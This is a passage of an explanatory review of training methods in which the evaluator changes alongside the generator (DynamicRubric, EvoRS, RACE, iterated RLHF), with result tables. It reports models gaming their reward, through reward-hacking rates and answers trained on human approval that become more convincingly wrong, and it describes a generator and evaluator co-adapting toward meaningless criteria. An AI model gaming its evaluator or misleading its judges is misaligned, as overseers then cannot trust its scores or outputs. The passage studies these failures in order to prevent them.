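| Creator-Appraiser, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Following the prompt less strongly | 64% | 0.47 |
| Pushing pictures away from reference images | 28% | 0.58 |

Both simpler methods could match or slightly beat the Creator-Appraiser on these two measures. Ren describes the simpler methods' pictures as blurry or flat and the Creator-Appraiser's as more varied, so the measures may not capture a real advantage. But Ren acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people find any of the pictures creative.

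The reset also limits how much the system can adapt. The Appraiser starts from the same state each time, so a given picture always earns the same reward. Overall, it is a fixed evaluator with a learning step inside it. It would reward the hundredth picture in a style as highly as the first, whereas the observer that Hughes and colleagues describe would have learned the style by then. Ren suggests giving the Appraiser a memory in future work.

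### New comparisons for a reward model

Developers of language models can keep an evaluator current more directly by collecting new judgements of the generator's latest outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied this procedure systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using simulated preferences instead of people's. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but later rounds brought smaller gains.

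Starting each round from the original generator was reliable, but it limited how far optimisation could go. Other starting points often left the generator unable to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. Improving the evaluator later may therefore not undo what the generator learned from a worse one.

Fresh judgements help only if the judges can recognise the problem. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people. If the same people then judged new outputs, the next reward model would learn from their mistakes.

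### Rubrics written for the current answers

New human judgements are expensive, so several methods from 2026 use language models to update the evaluator. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes one such method. It is meant to address saturation, which here means that the generator has improved until all its answers satisfy broad criteria such as clarity.

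In DynamicRubric, the generator writes eight answers to a prompt. A second model, the rubric writer, reads all eight and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria intended to separate them. A third model, whose parameters stay fixed, applies the criteria to each answer. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

In one example, the task is to estimate the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence. An untrained rubric writer produced criteria for whether each answer used the right formula, showed its steps, stayed on topic and gave its choice in the required format. Two answers met all these criteria and scored 15 each, although one had assumed an absurdly fast rotation. After training, the rubric writer's criteria covered details such as how an answer had estimated the speed and the mass. The better answer then scored 53 and the other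 24.

The rubric writer learns from two rewards. The first favours criteria that divide the current answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion contributes v(1 − v), which is zero when every answer passes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half do. Reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, so a rubric could earn the maximum while ranking bad answers above good ones.

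The second reward therefore favors criteria that score better answers higher. The researchers took prompts from Nectar, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with seven answers ranked by GPT-4. The rubric writer sees only the generator's current answers, but the program also applies the resulting criteria to the seven ranked answers. The rubric writer gets a higher reward if its criteria put those seven in the same order as GPT-4 did.

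The researchers used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with the same model trained on other rewards. The table shows win rates, in per cent, on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, each with two judges.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, DeepSeek judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 judge | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
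| No further training | 38.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 50.6 | 40.2 | 15.3 | 6.8 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5 | 54.1 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| DynamicRubric, 8 billion parameters | 67.1 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 19.7 |

DynamicRubric came first with both judges, even though its rubric writer was small. But the larger model that wrote the fixed rubrics saw only the prompts and had no training for the task, while DynamicRubric's rubric writer had seen the answers and had trained on ranked examples. A rubric writer with those advantages might do well even if it stopped changing after that training.

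A second experiment tested more directly whether the rubric writer needs updating. After one round of training, the researchers continued to train the generator with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the generator's current answers. The generator improved more with the updated rubric writer on all four benchmarks. The updated rubric writer had also received more training, which could be part of the reason. But in the researchers' tests, more training on the original generator's answers could make a rubric writer less accurate, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the result.

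The ranked answers improved accuracy less than the reward for dividing current answers did. On six sets of answers with known preferences, the rubric writer averaged 58.1% accuracy with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for dividing current answers. The test was short and every version started from the same point, so it doesn't show how a rubric writer would do without ranked answers over many rounds, when small errors of direction could build up.

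### Changing how the scores are calculated

Adding a criterion to a rubric may do little to discourage the fault it covers. Suppose a generator learns to invent statistics, and its developers add a criterion about evidence. If a judge gives one overall score from 1 to 10, an otherwise impressive answer with false statistics may still get an 8. A fixed deduction for each false statistic would discourage them more.

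*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the whole scoring procedure change, including the criteria, how a judge marks answers against them, and the formula that combines the marks. Every five training steps, a language-model agent examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the procedure, and proposes several repairs. The program tests each repair on the same set of recent answers and adopts one only if it reduces the targeted fault without making already useful scores worse.

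The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and to play fictional characters. Three stronger language models from different companies judged the final outputs. The researchers separately checked for known reward-hacking patterns, using a list they had hidden from the agent.

| Reward | Writing score | Writing, hacking rate (%) | Roleplay score | Roleplay, hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
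| No further training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Rubrics adapted to pairs of answers | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

Updating the criteria was not enough on its own. The two earlier methods that did so (fourth and fifth rows) produced no better quality than fixed rubrics, and in roleplay all four methods, fixed and updated, left the model worse than before training. EvoRS avoided this decline. It beat the best fixed rubric by only half a point in writing, but by nearly six in roleplay.

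Li and colleagues also started a new run with EvoRS's final scoring procedure and kept it fixed throughout. The writing score was 56.3, compared with 57.0 when the procedure changed during training, and the roleplay score was 60.6, compared with 65.7. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that changing an evaluator during training can help, because the fixed procedure already included everything EvoRS had added by the end of training.

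Its final procedure may have suited a generator that no longer had its early faults, but not one that still had them. The experiment therefore counts against this fixed procedure, but it doesn't rule out one designed from the start to cover both early and late faults.

### When the generator and evaluator share a mistake

Letting both sides learn creates a danger that a fixed evaluator doesn't have: the two can keep adapting to each other without improving the output. Suppose a rubric writer is rewarded only for criteria that divide a program's melodies into those that pass and those that fail. Its first criterion is whether a melody contains a trill. Half of them do, so it earns the maximum reward. The program then learns to put a trill in every melody. The criterion no longer divides them, so the rubric writer replaces it with one about long pauses, and the program learns to add those too.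 Training appears to be going well because the rubric writer keeps finding differences and the program keeps satisfying the criteria, but the melodies have filled up with trills and pauses that no listener wanted.

An evaluator that changes with the generator is harder to study than a fixed one because its flaws change too. Each model's success also depends partly on the other's tendencies. The danger may be greater if the two are copies of one model, since they are likely to share preferences from the start.

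Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, go further and use a single network to both answer prompts and write rubrics. Their method, RACE, responds to a failure they observed when such a network alternated between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. They tracked how often every answer to a prompt got the same score, which gives GRPO, the usual training method, no training signal. The share of such prompts was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

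Equal scores can arise because the rubric is poor or because the answers are nearly the same, and a new rubric helps only in the first case. RACE therefore checks how varied the answers are. If they differ in wording or meaning but get equal scores, RACE saves a pair to train the rubric writer. It switches from answering to rubric writing when equal, high scores become common, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

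The weak point is how RACE decides which of the two saved answers is better. It uses the old rubric's scores, even though it saved the pair because that rubric could hardly tell the answers apart. A new rubric then earns

(new gap between the scores) / (old gap, or 0.05 if the old gap is smaller)

with the result limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric put answer A ahead of answer B by 0.02. A new rubric that puts A ahead by 0.04 earns 0.8, and one that puts B ahead by 0.04 earns −0.8. If B is in fact the better answer, training punishes the rubric that got it right. When the old scores are exactly equal, a preset rule for breaking ties decides which answer should win.

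This doesn't seem to have ruined the results. Chen and colleagues report that RACE beat the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight of their tasks, which included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its rubrics also separated good answers from bad better on two independent sets of labelled pairs. The old rubric's small preferences may be right often enough to be useful, and the judge that applies the rubrics stays fixed, which limits how far the scores can drift. But nothing in the formula would correct a preference that the answers and rubrics had come to share.

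### What can serve as an anchor?

An anchor is a source of judgements that the generator and evaluator can't change. Human labels are the most direct kind, as long as people can still judge the outputs. Existing work, such as paintings or ranked answers, is easier to get, but it doesn't change as the generator improves. The answers in Nectar came from models available in 2023. A rubric writer can learn from them that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, but probably not how to choose between two answers that are both better than anything in the dataset.

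Preventing drift can also conflict with allowing real change. If a program invents a good new style, an anchor made of older work may pull the evaluator back towards the older style. If the developers loosen the anchor, the evaluator can follow the new style, but it can also follow the trills, and they can't tell from the scores alone which it is doing.

A held-out judge, which takes no part in training, can supply a reference score. But developers who use that score to decide when to stop training, or which method to keep, are selecting for outputs that the judge scores highly. This selection is much weaker than the optimization in training, but over many decisions the judge's mistakes will start to influence the result.

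### Who judged the improvements?

None of these projects used its changing evaluator as the main evidence that its outputs had improved.

| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking the Mould* | the classifier | the 120 image measurements | the researchers |
| Creator-Appraiser | part of the Appraiser, reset for each image | the reward formula and most of the network | two other models, for colour images |
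| DynamicRubric | the rubric writer | the model applying the rubrics, and the ranked answers | two language models, and tests with known answers |
| EvoRS | the criteria, marking and formula | the model doing the marking | three language models |
| RACE | the network that wrote answers and rubrics | the model applying the rubrics | benchmark tasks |

Scores from a changing evaluator can't be compared over time, so measuring progress requires scoring old and new outputs by the same standard. If a generator averaged 0.6 under last month's rubrics and again under this month's, it may have improved while the rubrics became stricter, or neither may have changed. In DynamicRubric, an answer's score even depends on which other answers the rubric writer saw.

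Changing the evaluator can provide a better training signal, at least over one or two updates in DynamicRubric and a single training run in EvoRS, but the evidence does not show that evaluators must always change. In the same experiments, fixed judges that took no part in training could still detect the improvement. A fixed judge may therefore remain useful for measurement after it is no longer safe to optimise against.

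But those experiments weren't a hard test of the fixed judges. DynamicRubric and EvoRS trained generators with between 4 and 8 billion parameters and used much more capable models as judges. An 8-billion-parameter model can improve a great deal without writing anything that GPT-4.1 couldn't assess. *Breaking the Mould* comes closest to testing outputs that leave an old style behind, but it had no independent judge. None of these studies tested the case that matters most for this question, a generator that has become better than every available judge.

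If the evaluator changed with the generator, someone would have to decide whether the revised evaluator was better than the old one. Jennings's idea of creative autonomy would let the system decide, but it doesn't ensure that the new standards are better. A computable rule for revising the evaluator is also subject to the limit described earlier, unless it receives information from outside.

DynamicRubric's developers do have one outside source of evidence, the users of WeChat Search. They used the method to train a model that answers questions there and handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a randomised comparison with the previous production model, people searched more, stayed longer and more often responded positively. Users' reactions can change as their needs and tastes do, without anyone rewriting a rubric. But people may stay longer either because the answers are good or because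 the first one didn't help. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* also gives no figures for the gains, and the test did not include a model trained on fixed rubrics.
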